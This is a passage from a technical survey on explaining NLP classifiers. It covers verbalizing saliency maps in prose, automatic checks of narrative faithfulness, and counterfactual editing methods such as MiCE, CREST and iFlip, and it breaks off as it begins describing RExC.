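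Human experts seem to combine these kinds of explanation by being selective. Chockler and Halpern imagine a radiologist explaining to a colleague why a brain scan shows no tumour. She points to the most suspicious regions, explains why she thinks they are harmless, and may add what would have to look different for her to change her mind. These parts are a highlight, a rationale in ordinary sentences and a counterfactual. Her colleague can follow the explanation because all three parts concern only the same few regions.

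## Putting a saliency map into words

The most direct way to combine a saliency map with prose is to write the prose from the map. Feldhus and colleagues studied this step, called verbalization, because people without specialist training find saliency maps hard to interpret, especially for long texts. They compared a program that fills in sentence templates with a language model that writes its own sentences. Readers preferred the language model's text, although it reported the saliency scores less accurately. Much of the later research aims to correct this.

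### The explainer and the verbalizer

Verbalization has two steps. In the first, an explainer e takes the text W and the model m and returns a saliency map S:

e(W, m) = S

In the second, a verbalizer v takes the text and the map and returns sentences, Sᵥ:

v(W, S) = Sᵥ

The model m is used only in the first step. The verbalizer has no access to it, so it can't correct a poor map, and anything it adds to the scores must come from a source other than the model. Feldhus and colleagues therefore judge verbalizations by their explainer-faithfulness, how accurately the sentences report the map, whether or not the map is faithful to the model. A verbalization fails this test if it cites a word that isn't in the text, or if it presents a word that counted against the label as a reason for it.

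A sentence about every score would be accurate but unreadable, so the verbalizer has to leave most of them out. Coverage measures how much of the map remains:

Coverage(Sᵥ) = Σ|vᵢ| / ‖S‖

Coverage is the sum of the absolute scores of the words that the sentences mention, divided by the same sum for the whole map. Suppose a classifier labels "Dull plot but superb acting" as positive, with the scores dull −0.40, plot −0.05, but 0.15, superb 0.80 and acting 0.20. The absolute scores add up to 1.60. A sentence that mentions only "superb" has a coverage of 0.80/1.60 = 0.50, and mentioning "dull" as well raises it to 1.20/1.60 = 0.75.

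Feldhus and colleagues aim for sentences that include the most influential words, rather than for a coverage of 1. In their experiments, they counted only positive scores because they were explaining only the predicted label. Under this measure, "superb" covers 0.80/1.15 = 0.70 of the map, and mentioning "dull" adds nothing to the coverage.

A verbalization can have high coverage and still misreport the map, because coverage does not reflect whether a word counted for or against the prediction. The sentence "The review is positive because of 'superb' and 'dull'" also scores 0.75 on the first version, although "dull" counted against a positive prediction.

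### Filling in a template

The first verbalizer searches the map for phrases worth mentioning and inserts them into hand-written sentences, without using a language model. Feldhus and colleagues argue that people find longer phrases easier to interpret than scattered words, though listing the highest-scoring words would give better coverage.

The span search moves a window along the text and adds up the scores of adjacent words. A related search also tries groups of nearby words with gaps between them. Each candidate then gets an average score per word, which has to exceed a threshold that depends on the scores of the text's most salient words. (For news articles, the researchers used a rule based on the standard deviation of the scores instead.) With a window of three words, the example has three candidates:

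- "Dull plot but": (−0.40 − 0.05 + 0.15) / 3 = −0.10
- "plot but superb": (−0.05 + 0.15 + 0.80) / 3 = 0.30
- "but superb acting": (0.15 + 0.80 + 0.20) / 3 = 0.38

If the threshold is 0.35, only the last phrase passes. The program pools the phrases from both searches with the five highest-scoring single words, joins neighbours into longer phrases, and keeps those with the best coverage. It then fills in a template to produce a sentence such as "The phrase 'but superb acting' was most important for this prediction."

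Feldhus and colleagues call this method faithful by design because it copies its words from the text and selects them by their scores. But the sentence leaves out "dull", the main evidence against the label, and does not show that "superb" counted four times as much as "acting". Nor does it explain, as a free-text rationale normally would, why superb acting should make a review positive. The method's main practical advantage is speed. The program verbalized 25,000 reviews in under two minutes on an ordinary processor.

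### Giving the scores to GPT-3.5

The second verbalizer is a prompt for GPT-3.5, the language model behind ChatGPT in March 2023. The prompt contains the text with each word's score in brackets after it, as in "definitely (0.75) a (0.14) girl (-0.31) movie (0.15)". The researchers first tried putting the words and scores in separate lists, but GPT-3.5 matched more words with the wrong scores with that format.

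The prompt also includes the predicted label and a note that the scores were computed after the prediction, so the classifier can't have used them. This is followed by an instruction to explain the prediction briefly, based on the scores. Because the prompt included the label, the researchers deleted the label and its close synonyms from GPT-3.5's explanation before showing it to anyone who had to guess the label.

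A typical output contains a sentence such as "These words are associated with positive emotions and experiences." Like a free-text rationale, this sentence connects the words with the label, so the output is more of a hybrid than the template's sentence. But the connection comes from GPT-3.5's general knowledge, because the map contains only numbers.

### What readers could predict

The study's ten participants had a background in computational linguistics but little or no experience of explanation methods. The models to be explained were two versions of BERT, an older language model that researchers often train as a classifier. One labelled IMDb film reviews as positive or negative, and the other sorted AG News articles into four topics. The saliency maps came from Integrated Gradients, which averages a model's gradients along a path from a neutral input to the actual one.

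Feldhus and colleagues chose 80 reviews and 120 articles of at most 80 tokens. They excluded texts whose scores were spread very evenly, which biased the sample towards maps that are relatively easy to put into words. Participants read a text with one explanation, guessed the label BERT had given it, and rated the explanation from 1 to 7 for helpfulness and ease of understanding. Seven people judged each item. For the reviews, the study also included highlights from a separately trained model.

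| Explanation | Correct guesses, IMDb (%) | IMDb, BERT wrong (%) | Correct guesses, AG News (%) | AG News, BERT wrong (%) | Helpfulness, IMDb / AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 90.75 | 74.49 | 79.83 | 70.17 | 4.73 / 5.26 |
| Highlight | 85.94 | 58.43 | – | – | 4.19 / – |
| Template text | 87.50 | 63.90 | 79.50 | 69.37 | 4.46 / 4.65 |
| GPT-3.5 text | 94.06 | 84.65 | 77.60 | 64.53 | 5.80 / 5.63 |

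The researchers deliberately included many texts that BERT had mislabelled, including 20 of the 80 reviews and 56 of the 120 articles. Someone who ignored the explanations and gave every text its correct label would have scored 75 per cent on the reviews and 53 per cent on the articles. Participants did better than this with every explanation, so the explanations probably told them something about BERT. We can't tell exactly how much, because nobody guessed without an explanation.

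Nearly all the difference between heat maps and GPT-3.5 text comes from the reviews and articles that BERT mislabelled. The averages imply that when BERT labelled a review correctly, participants guessed right about 97 per cent of the time with GPT-3.5 text and 96 per cent with heat maps. For correctly labelled articles, the figures were about 89 and 88 per cent. On mislabelled texts, participants' accuracy with GPT-3.5 text was ten points higher than with heat maps for reviews and almost six points lower for articles.

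One possible reason is that GPT-3.5 sometimes questioned the prediction, although the prompt did not ask it to. It did so for 11 of the 20 mislabelled reviews and 13 of the 56 mislabelled articles, with remarks such as "it is unclear why the classifier predicted this article as 'Business'". When there are only two labels, such a remark reveals the predicted label even if the label itself is deleted, because the reader can infer that it is the one that doesn't fit the review. When there are four topics, the remark rules out only the most obvious one. Feldhus and colleagues also attribute the lower accuracy on articles to the number of alternatives, citing Jacovi and colleagues' argument that a saliency map does not specify its contrast case.

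Participants rated GPT-3.5 text highest for helpfulness and ease of understanding on both data sets, even though it led to the fewest correct guesses on AG News. Those who guessed an article's label wrong after reading the GPT-3.5 text still rated it 5.10 for ease of understanding, compared with 4.08 for heat maps after a wrong guess. High ratings are therefore poor evidence that an explanation has informed its readers.

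Participants found the templates easier to understand than heat maps for reviews (4.67 vs. 4.35) but slightly harder for articles (4.90 vs. 5.02). They found the templates less helpful than heat maps for both.

### What the language model added and changed

Feldhus and colleagues also counted how often GPT-3.5 added information that nobody could check against the saliency map. It included associations between words and labels in 47.5 per cent of its texts about reviews and 90 per cent of those about articles. It summarized the input or the decision in 10 and 27.5 per cent, respectively. The eight participants who filled in a final questionnaire found these additions the most useful, rating associations 4.50 out of 5 and summaries 4.75, compared with 2.38 for numerical scores.

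GPT-3.5's general knowledge also affected which words it reported as important. For an article that BERT had classified as business news, GPT-3.5 listed "group" and "growth", although their scores were among the lowest in the text. Both words suit a business story, which may be why they appeared. GPT-3.5 also tended to leave out high-scoring words that seem uninformative, such as function words. This is a serious fault in an explanation, because a high score on "the" may be the only sign that a classifier has learned something strange.

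GPT-3.5 also misinterpreted negative scores. It read them correctly in all its texts about articles, but in only 72.5 per cent of those about reviews. The word "negative" often caused the confusion, because it also appeared in the label "negative sentiment". One text explained such a label by the "high negative importance scores" of certain words, but those words had counted towards positive sentiment, so a reader would have learned the opposite of what the map showed.

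GPT-3.5 also sometimes changed the words it quoted. It corrected capitals and spelling, and shortened "not reliable" to "unreliable". In one review it turned "good premise" into "bad premise". A reader with the review at hand could spot that mistake, but would need the saliency map to notice a misread minus sign.

An automatic test seems to confirm that GPT-3.5 text carries less information about BERT than template text does. Feldhus and colleagues trained another language model, T5, to predict BERT's label from the verbalization alone. T5 was correct for 94 per cent of reviews and 92 per cent of articles when given template text, but for only 81 and 69 per cent when given GPT-3.5 text.

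These results may exaggerate the difference. The GPT-3.5 figures correspond to 65 out of 80 and 83 out of 120, which suggests that they come from the items in the human study, many of which BERT got wrong. The template figures don't match any whole number out of 80 or 120, so they probably come from a larger and easier set.

### Checking the narration

Later researchers have mostly verbalized saliency scores for tables of data, which have few features, each with a clear meaning. In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) developed an automatic check for such texts. One language model writes a short narrative about the four features with the largest SHAP scores. A second model extracts each feature's rank, direction and value from the narrative, and a program compares them with the table. To test the check, the researchers scrambled the scores for 60 narratives, and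 the check found errors in all of them. It wrongly rejected only one of 53 correct human-written narratives.

Four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got at least 96 per cent of the directions right and between 82 and 98 per cent of the ranks. Narratives the researchers wrote were no more accurate on direction, at about 97 per cent.

The models did worse when the scores contradicted common sense. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues reversed the signs in the tables, so that scoring goals appeared to reduce a football team's chance of a man-of-the-match award. For 15 to 31 per cent of features, the models gave the original, sensible direction rather than the reversed one in the table. Their usual error rate would have produced about 4 per cent. In tables about students, they made this mistake most often for past exam failures. High accuracy on ordinary tables therefore doesn't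 show that a model would report unexpected patterns, which are the ones people most need explained.

In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026), the same kind of check is part of the writing process. DeepSeek-V3 wrote 100 narratives, and the check found errors in 31 of them. In one case the table showed that a lack of family support raised a student's predicted chance of passing, but the narrative described it as a disadvantage. A model then revised the faulty narratives using a list of their errors. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 did both the checking and the revising, the number with errors fell from 30 to 3. (The starting number is 30 rather than 31 because the checking model judged one narrative differently on a second reading.)

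He and Martens also tried adding a model that suggested ways to make the prose more coherent. This left 28 narratives with errors in one version of the system and 25 in another. Some of the suggestions grouped similar features, which changed their ranking, and others reversed a feature's stated effect to make it sound more natural. Editing for style can therefore directly reduce explainer-faithfulness.

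Newer models make fewer copying errors. In *Who Are You Explaining To?*, Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) gave tables of SHAP scores for diabetes and stroke predictions to Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4. Both models wrote general-purpose narratives from a single prompt, with no revision, and the narratives agreed almost perfectly with the tables on values, directions and ranks.

Accuracy fell when the researchers adapted the narratives to patients. Their system, XstrAI, uses one model to plan the text, another to write it and a third to review it, all working from the same fixed record of the evidence. In one case the reviewer caught a draft that listed hypertension and gender as reasons for a stroke prediction, although both had counted against it. Even so, the system's final narratives for patients matched the table on direction only 70 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for patient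 narratives from a single prompt.

Some of the other changes were intentional. XstrAI omitted numbers from its narratives for patients and moved up features that patients can change, such as body mass index, which changed the feature ranking. But XstrAI was not designed to change a feature's direction. The lower figure may be partly due to vaguer wording, from which the checking model could not extract a direction. Three other language models, acting as judges, still ranked XstrAI's narratives first for patients, so the preferred text was not the most accurate, as in the study of GPT-3.5.

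All these checks compare only certain statements in the narrative with the map, and they take the map as correct. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, argue that most verbalizations just list scores and that readers need a connected story. In their example, a model rates a loan applicant as a good credit risk, and the amount requested has a score of +0.13. A list that repeats this number could mislead readers, because a plus sign in this table means a push towards bad risk. Their story, which is clearer and agrees with the scores, explains that the amount pushed towards bad risk but that the applicant's age and other factors outweighed it.

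But the story also claims that the model "starts by looking at" the amount and then turns to the applicant's age. SHAP scores have no such order in time, so the narrative invents a process. A check of ranks, directions and values would not detect this. One of the measures that Cedro and Martens propose would even reward a strong sequence. It uses perplexity (PPL), which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict, and compares the text with a version whose sentences are in random order:

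Continuous Structure Rate = (PPL of shuffled text − PPL of ordered text) / PPL of ordered text

The rate is higher when the sentences depend more on their order. This is a reasonable way to distinguish a story from a list, but a false story could score as well as a true one.

### Templates and toolkits today

Templates are still used, even now that language models are available. *MorphoSHAP* (2026), a method for explaining image classifiers, uses fixed rules to turn SHAP values into short descriptions of the shapes that mattered, in order to avoid invented content. It adds up the scores for each kind of shape and describes at most three kinds that support the prediction. Like the template for "Dull plot but superb acting", it leaves out any evidence against the prediction.

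The language-model approach can convey most of a map if it has good data. Clinical narratives in *NEURON* (2026) mentioned features that accounted for 94 per cent of the total SHAP attribution, a measure much like coverage. The narratives also scored 0.81 on criteria meant to reflect human needs, compared with 0.56 for the raw SHAP values.

Among applications to text classifiers, *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to the original study. This toolkit produces saliency maps by eight methods and scores them for faithfulness, plausibility and complexity. Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion parameters, then describes the maps and their scores in text that users can read next to a heat map. Comparing several maps first is useful because a verbalizer describes its map without checking it. In a test on film reviews, no method did best on all three properties.

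Dhaini and colleagues try to prevent unfaithful text by asking Llama only to describe the scores, not to give its own reasons for the prediction. That may not be enough, since the prompt for GPT-3.5 also told it to rely on the scores. They tested the toolkit with 20 people before adding the language model, so the study did not evaluate the descriptions. Hong and Roth tested fluent rewriting for text models and found that it did little to help another model predict the explained model's answers.

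Even a perfect verbalization has the limitations of its map. Feldhus and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not solve what they call the causality problem, the lack of a contrast case. The score of 0.80 does not establish that another word would have changed the label, though the sentence "The review is positive because of 'superb'" suggests that it would have.

They propose showing verbalizations alongside counterfactuals, for example in an interactive system. A reader could then see whether the classifier labels "Dull plot but passable acting" as negative. If the label stayed positive, the reader would know not to take the sentence about "superb" as a claim about what would change the output.

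## Joining highlights with counterfactual edits

Feldhus and colleagues propose showing a verbalization next to a counterfactual, which someone has to produce. A saliency map can help by suggesting which words to change, and since 2020 researchers have built several programs on this idea. Some researchers have also done the reverse, using edited texts to train the model that marks the words or to test whether a saliency map marks the right ones.

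### Mask and fill

The basic method has a mask stage and an edit stage. In the mask stage, a program replaces the highest-scoring words with gaps, such as "dull" and "slow" in the review "The film is dull, slow and long". In the edit stage, a language model called the editor receives the text with the desired label in front, as in "positive: The film is ___, ___ and long", and fills the gaps, perhaps with "gripping" and "brisk". The program then runs the new sentence through the classifier to check whether the label has changed.

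An untrained editor might fill the gaps with more complaints, since "and long" suggests them. Researchers therefore train it on labelled texts. They hide some words of a negative review, put "negative" in front, and have the editor restore the missing words, so it learns which words go with which label. To get a counterfactual, they swap the label.

Three measures are standard for judging the result:

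- Validity is the share of edited texts that receive the intended label.
- Closeness is the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the original. Lower values mean closer texts. Replacing two of the review's seven words gives 2/7, or 0.29.
- Fluency is usually the perplexity that a language model such as GPT-2 assigns to the edited text, where lower values mean more predictable wording.

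More gaps make it easier for the editor to change the label, but they also make the text less like the original. The methods differ mainly in how they choose the gaps and how they handle this trade-off.

### MiCE searches for a small edit

The method comes from *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020). Its program, MiCE, uses gradients to choose which words to mask. It sums the absolute values of each token's gradients. This measures how much a token matters but not in which direction, so MiCE may also mask words that counted against the label.

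To keep the edit small, MiCE runs a binary search over the share of tokens to mask, between 0 and 55 per cent. If any of the filled-in texts changes the label, the search tries a smaller share; otherwise it tries a larger one. At each of four steps the editor generates 15 versions, and MiCE keeps the three texts for which the classifier gives the new label the highest probability. If the label still hasn't changed, these become the starting points for another round, with at most three rounds in total. Each round after the first involves 3 × 4 × 15 = 180 candidate texts, and editing an average film review takes about 15 seconds.

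MiCE checks every candidate edit with the classifier it is explaining, so its successful edits are counterfactuals in the strict sense. It changed the label of all 5,000 film reviews in the test, 99 per cent of newsgroup posts and 92 per cent of multiple-choice reading questions, altering 17, 26 and 33 per cent of the words, respectively.

Some of MiCE's edits revealed more than a saliency map could have. In one favourable review, MiCE changed the rating from "7/10" to "4/10", and the classifier's output became negative although the text still praised the film. Ross and colleagues examined the 902 reviews for which MiCE needed to change at most 5 per cent of the words. To make reviews positive, MiCE removed low ratings and inserted high ones far more often than their frequency in the reviews would predict, and it did the opposite to make reviews negative. The classifier had evidently learned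 to rely on the score, at least sometimes regardless of the rest of the review.

Calling MiCE's edits "minimal" is a slight exaggeration, as Ross and colleagues acknowledge. The search finds a small share of tokens to mask, but it does not check whether part of the resulting edit would have been enough to change the prediction. Other edits can also be informative. In 76 reviews that people had also edited, MiCE changed only about 30 per cent of the words that the people had changed.

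Ross and colleagues tested what the gradients contributed by training editors on texts with gaps chosen at random instead of by gradient. On film reviews, the success rate stayed at 100 per cent, but the edits grew from 17 to 26 per cent of the words. On the reading questions, success also fell, from 92 to 80 per cent. The label in front of the text mattered at least as much. When it was left out of both training and editing, the edits to film reviews took up 37 per cent of the words.

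### CREST replaces the search with a trained highlighter

Treviso and colleagues thought the search took too much computation and suspected that requiring the smallest edit made the text worse. In CREST, the marking component of the highlighter described in the first section chooses which words to mask, up to a fixed budget, and the editor fills the gaps without any search.

The CREST paper compared its method with a modified MiCE that had the same small editor, a different classifier, and no final check on the label. The results for IMDb film reviews were as follows:

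| Who or what made the edits | Validity (%) | Closeness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.44 | 0.14 | 72.89 |
| MiCE, binary search | 72.13 | 0.20 | 76.72 |
| MiCE, 30% masked | 76.80 | 0.39 | 79.35 |
| CREST, 30% masked | 75.82 | 0.33 | 67.29 |
| MiCE, 50% masked | 83.20 | 0.65 | 89.92 |
| CREST, 50% masked | 93.24 | 0.66 | 50.69 |

With half the words masked, CREST has a clear lead in validity. But a closeness of 0.66 means that the edits amount to two-thirds of the review's length, so a reader can hardly tell which changes mattered. People achieved the same validity with about a fifth as many changes. With 30 per cent masked, CREST's validity is slightly below MiCE's, but its edits are more fluent and closer to the original.

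The perplexity figures also need caution, because more predictable text isn't necessarily better written. CREST's edits at 50 per cent have lower perplexity than the original reviews, which scored 66.51. But when two annotators rated 50 reviews for naturalness on a five-point scale, CREST's edits averaged 3.44, compared with 4.36 for edits by people and 2.29 for MiCE's. Stock phrases lower perplexity, and CREST's edits contain many. For instance, CREST turned a recommendation of a film about Yitzhak Rabin's assassination into a complaint that begins "This is the worst film".

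Treviso and colleagues also used SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. With half the words masked, MiCE's validity was higher here (84.48 against 81.23 per cent), but its edits were larger (0.52 against 0.41).

None of these validity scores alone establishes that an edit changed the explained model's output, as an explanation requires. Treviso and colleagues measured validity as how often a separate classifier gave an edited text the intended label, which is enough when the edits are used as training data.

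An edit can get the intended label from CREST's own classifying component but not from the separate classifier used to measure validity. When Treviso and colleagues discarded the edits that failed on CREST's own component, validity at 30 per cent masking rose from 75.82 to 86.36 per cent, so the separate classifier still rejected about one in seven of the remaining edits. The filtered training set was 85 per cent of the size of the full one, which suggests that about 85 per cent of CREST's edits at this masking level had worked on its own model. This 85 per cent is more relevant than the 75.82 per cent for judging CREST as an explanation method.

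A separate classifier is also an unreliable judge of whether the edited text deserves its new label. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) compared language models as judges of 45 edited texts and found that the rate of changed labels depended heavily on the judge. Even the best judge's figures differed from those of human annotators by an average of 22.78 per cent.

### Training the highlighter on the edits

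CREST also works in the other direction. Because its marking component is a network that can learn from its errors, the edited texts can improve the highlights. Treviso and colleagues train a new highlighter on pairs of texts, each consisting of an original with label y_f and its edited version with label y_c. It produces a highlight z and a prediction ŷ for the original, and z̃ and ỹ for the edited version. Training minimizes this loss:

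L = L_f(y_f, ŷ) + α L_c(y_c, ỹ) + λ Ω(z, z̃)

Ω(z, z̃) = ‖z − z\*‖² + ‖z̃ − z̃\*‖²

L_f and L_c train the model to classify the original and edited texts correctly. Each is large when the model gives its text's label a low probability. The agreement term, Ω, compares the highlights z with z\*, the words that the first highlighter marked for masking, and the highlights z̃ with z̃\*, the words that the editor inserted or replaced. The constants α and λ determine how much each term counts.

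In the example, z\* marks "dull" and "slow", so it is (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0), and z̃\* marks "gripping" and "brisk" in the same positions. If the new highlighter marks "dull" and "long" in the original, it misses one word and adds another, so the first part of Ω is 2. The penalty pushes the model to mark the words that distinguish the two reviews. It also pushes the new highlights to match the old ones, including any mistakes in them.

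Treviso and colleagues compared this method with ordinary training and with adding the edited texts to the training data. On film reviews, plausibility rose from 0.6733 to 0.6904, a gain about as large as the variation between training runs. Plausibility here is the chance that a word people had marked as important gets a higher score than one they hadn't, so guessing would give 0.5. The paper's measure of counterfactual simulability rose from 81.18 to 86.43 per cent. Adding the edited texts without the agreement term raised it to 84.54 per cent.

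The method brought almost no gain on inference. Plausibility went from 0.7735 to 0.7808 and counterfactual simulability from 70.01 to 70.69 per cent. Accuracy fell from 71.1 to 67.0 per cent on a revised version of SNLI, in which people had rewritten sentences to change the correct answer. This is a poor result for a method meant to teach a model how a text differs from its counterfactual. The agreement term is a more likely cause than the edits, since adding the edits as plain training data gave an accuracy of 71.6 per cent. The term's weight λ was a hundred times larger for SNLI than for film reviews.

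The improvement in counterfactual simulability is less convincing than it looks. Unlike in the usual counterfactual simulation test, nobody predicts anything. A program masks the highlighted words, an editor G fills the gaps, and the score is the share of N texts on which the classifier C changes its output:

(1/N) Σ [C(xₙ) ≠ C(G(xₙ ⊙ zₙ))]

The notation xₙ ⊙ zₙ stands for a text with its highlighted words masked. A high score means that this editor can change the label by editing the highlighted words, so the score roughly tests whether those words are necessary.

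However, an editor of the same kind also generated the training texts. The agreement term trained the highlighter to mark the words that such an editor changes. The classifier was trained on thousands of texts in that editor's style, each with the intended label, so it may have become better at detecting which label an edit was meant to produce. Both effects would raise the score even if the highlights were no more faithful than before.

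Other results from the same experiment don't dispel this doubt. The score did not improve (80.53 per cent) when Treviso and colleagues added human-written edits to the training data, which is what one would expect if the gain depended on familiarity with the editor. However, these edits increased the data by only 8 per cent, while CREST's doubled it, so quantity may explain the difference. They also measured forward simulatability, without an editor, by training a simple model to predict the classifier's output from the highlight. It hardly changed (91.70 to 91.93 per cent). The score is therefore weak evidence until someone repeats the measurement with an unrelated editor.

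### Edits as a test of saliency maps

Erasure tests produce unnatural inputs, which are a particular problem for models that generate text by predicting the next token, because these models have not been trained to handle gaps. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, use an editor to fill the gaps. They reason that if a saliency map marks the words that matter, an editor should be able to change the output by replacing only a few of those words.

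They tested maps for two versions of Gemma-2b, a small generative model. One was fine-tuned on each classification task, and the other was the general instruction-following model. The model's output is the label it predicts as the next word. To score a token, they subtract its influence on the runner-up label from its influence on the predicted label, so the map shows which tokens favour the predicted label over the runner-up. They then mask the 10 per cent of tokens with the highest scores, and the editor fills the gaps with text intended to change the output to the runner-up. If the output doesn't change, they mask 20 per cent, and so on up to 50. The best saliency method is the one that needs the least masking on average.

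To check whether the edited texts were unusually improbable under Gemma, the researchers measured the improbability of 200 original sentences and set a threshold that only 1 per cent of them exceeded. For the instruction-following version, more than 93 per cent of texts with mask symbols exceeded the threshold. Deleting the words instead put between 20 and 81 per cent over it, depending on the saliency method, while using an editor to replace them put between 1 and 11 per cent over. For the version with task-specific training, the share was close to zero whichever method was used, so the choice of method matters most for general-purpose models.

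The saliency methods ranked similarly with three different editors, a kind of check that CREST's score lacks. For the task-trained Gemma on short film-review sentences, the simplest gradient methods needed 32 to 36 per cent of the tokens, compared with 44 to 46 per cent for random choice. Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP did no better than random choice. For the instruction-following Gemma, the best method beat random choice by only three or four points on the same sentences, and no method consistently beat it on news articles.

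These averages understate the differences, because a text whose label never changed counts as 50 per cent. The result for Integrated Gradients may also reflect a coarse approximation, since the researchers averaged the gradients at only five points. The maps behind GPT-3.5's verbalizations came from Integrated Gradients on a different model, so they may not have been equally poor, but the result is a reason to test a map before building another explanation on it.

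When replacing a marked word changes the label, the cause may be the new word rather than the removal of the old one. If a map marked "film" in "The film is dull", the editor could replace it with "masterpiece", and the label might change although "film" had played no part in the original output. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh warn that an editor may exploit the classifier's shortcuts. The comparison with random words accounts for some of this, but a map could still score well by marking places where a new word has a lot of influence.

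### From small editors to large language models

MiCE and CREST date from a time when filling gaps required a specially trained editor. A program from 2023 avoids some of that training. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2023), in *TIGTEC*, mask important words one at a time and let a BERT-type model suggest up to 50 replacements for each. Every candidate receives a cost:

cost = −(p(target label | edit) − α · distance)

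The distance measures how much the edit differs in meaning from the original, and α was 0.3 in the main experiments. TIGTEC continues from the candidate with the lowest cost. With two labels, it accepts an edit only when the classifier gives the target label a probability of at least 0.65. TIGTEC succeeded on 98.2 per cent of film reviews and changed about 4 per cent of the words, while MiCE succeeded on 99.6 per cent and changed 18 per cent.

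Bhan and colleagues also compared ways of choosing which words to change. With random choice, TIGTEC succeeded 92.0 per cent of the time and changed 9.4 per cent of the words. With attention weights, which the classifier already computes as it processes the text, it succeeded 96.2 per cent of the time and changed 4.2 per cent of the words. SHAP scores gave almost the same result as attention weights. As with MiCE on film reviews, the main benefit of the saliency scores was smaller edits. The evidence for this benefit is strong, but the difference in success rate could easily be due to chance.

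Large language models can rewrite a text without masks or special training, but their edits don't reliably change a classifier's output as intended. McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, tested five methods on a BERT classifier. The older methods, which replace words using the classifier's internals, were good at changing its output. Large language models wrote more natural texts but often left the output unchanged. McAleese and Keane recommended combining the two approaches.

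One way to join highlights with counterfactual edits is to tell the language model which words matter to the classifier. In FIZLE, the method from *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024), the language model instead chooses the words itself and then edits a minimal set of them. The words it chooses may have nothing to do with the classifier, or may not even be in the text. In *FitCF* (2025), Wang, Feldhus and colleagues ran FIZLE with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and found that for 64.5 per cent of news articles, it listed at least one word that the article did not contain.

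FitCF uses a saliency map of a BERT classifier to guide a language model's counterfactual edits. The simple version, ZeroCF, puts the map's top words into a prompt together with the text and its label. The full version adds worked examples. To make these, it groups the texts in the data set by similarity, picks typical ones from each group, and edits them with ZeroCF. It keeps the edits that change BERT's output and includes them in the prompt for the next edit.

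FitCF changed more labels than FIZLE in most tests, but the language model that wrote each edit also classified it, and the edit counted as a success if that model gave it a new label. The scores therefore don't show how often FitCF's final edits would change BERT's output. This matters for explanation because BERT's saliency map identified the important words that guided those edits.

Wang and colleagues also tested FitCF without the important words in the prompt, using Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters. For news articles, the success rate fell by 2 to 4.5 points with three of the four saliency methods. The four runs without the words differed from one another by up to 4.5 points, so effects of this size may be noise. With the fourth method, simple gradients, the success rate fell from 77 to 41.5 per cent. But with the important words included, the edits had been almost as long as the articles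 (a closeness of 0.99), so the high success rate came from rewriting nearly everything. Halving the number of worked examples reduced success on news further, to between 13.5 and 18 per cent.

They report a strong correlation between the faithfulness of a saliency method and the quality of the edits it leads to. On news, ranking the methods by one faithfulness measure gave the same order as ranking them by edit quality. However, there were only four methods, and two unrelated rankings of four items match perfectly one time in 24. With three faithfulness measures and two data sets, a perfect match somewhere is not very surprising.

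*iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) provides the most informative test of what saliency contributes. Like MiCE, iFlip checks each edit with the classifier it is explaining. If the output hasn't changed, a language model tries again with feedback until an edit succeeds. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of important words from a saliency map, or the language model's comments on its own attempt. Stopping at the first success is important because further attempts sometimes undid a successful edit.

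To isolate the effect of the saliency scores, the researchers also supplied random words and the least important words. The table shows how often iFlip changed a BERT classifier's output when the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 wrote the edits. The rows for the least and most important words are averages of the published results for four saliency methods.

| Feedback after a failed edit | Film reviews (%) | News (%) | SNLI, premise edited (%) | SNLI, hypothesis edited (%) | Mean (%) |
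|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4 | 74.2 | 50.8 | 77.8 | 74.8 |
| Random words | 97.0 | 79.4 | 67.2 | 76.4 | 80.0 |
| Least important words | 97.2 | 75.7 | 58.1 | 76.5 | 76.9 |
| Most important words | 97.3 | 76.8 | 59.1 | 77.2 | 77.6 |

The most important words helped slightly more than the least important ones, but random words helped more than either. With SHAP, the least important words even beat the most important on three of the four tasks. Naming some words seems to encourage the model to try something different, and which words are named hardly affects whether the label changes. But Wang, Wang and Feldhus found that pointing to the most important words instead of the least important reduced the number of edits by 11 per cent. Saliency also made edits smaller in MiCE and TIGTEC.

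There is little sign that models larger than OLMo 2, the smallest of the three tested, make better use of the list. When Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, wrote the edits, telling it only how confident the classifier was worked at least as well as any of the saliency methods on all four tasks.

In a user study in the same paper, three participants preferred iFlip's edits to those of FIZLE and CGG, a 2025 method that puts the top quarter of the words into the prompt. But the version of iFlip they rated used the language model's written comments as feedback, rather than a saliency map.

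Wang, Wang and Feldhus suggest that the effect was weak because their language models did not keep to the words on the list and often rephrased whole sentences. A list in a prompt does not force the model to edit only those words, whereas the saliency map in MiCE, CREST and TIGTEC determines which words the editor can replace.

Showing the saliency map next to such an edit could easily mislead a reader. If the map marks "dull" but the language model has also rewritten the end of the review, the new label may be due to words the map never marked. A program can find these extra changes by comparing the two texts, undo them, and run the classifier again. If the classifier still gives the new label, editing the marked words was enough to change it, and the reader can take the map and the edit as referring to the same words.

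## Tying free-text rationales to highlights and outside knowledge

Verbalization ties prose to a saliency map, but it has no dependable source of background knowledge. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to generate explanations that use outside knowledge and still depend on the words that drove the output. Some train a new model to write an explanation from a highlight, and others give the highlight to an existing language model.

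### How RExC gets from words to reasons

Majumder, Camburu and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations*, built a model called RExC that produces a highlight, a free-text rationale and a label. One of their examples comes from natural language inference. The premise is about men in a bicycle race, the hypothesis is about people riding bikes, and the correct label is "entailment", because the first implies the second. RExC reaches the label in five steps:

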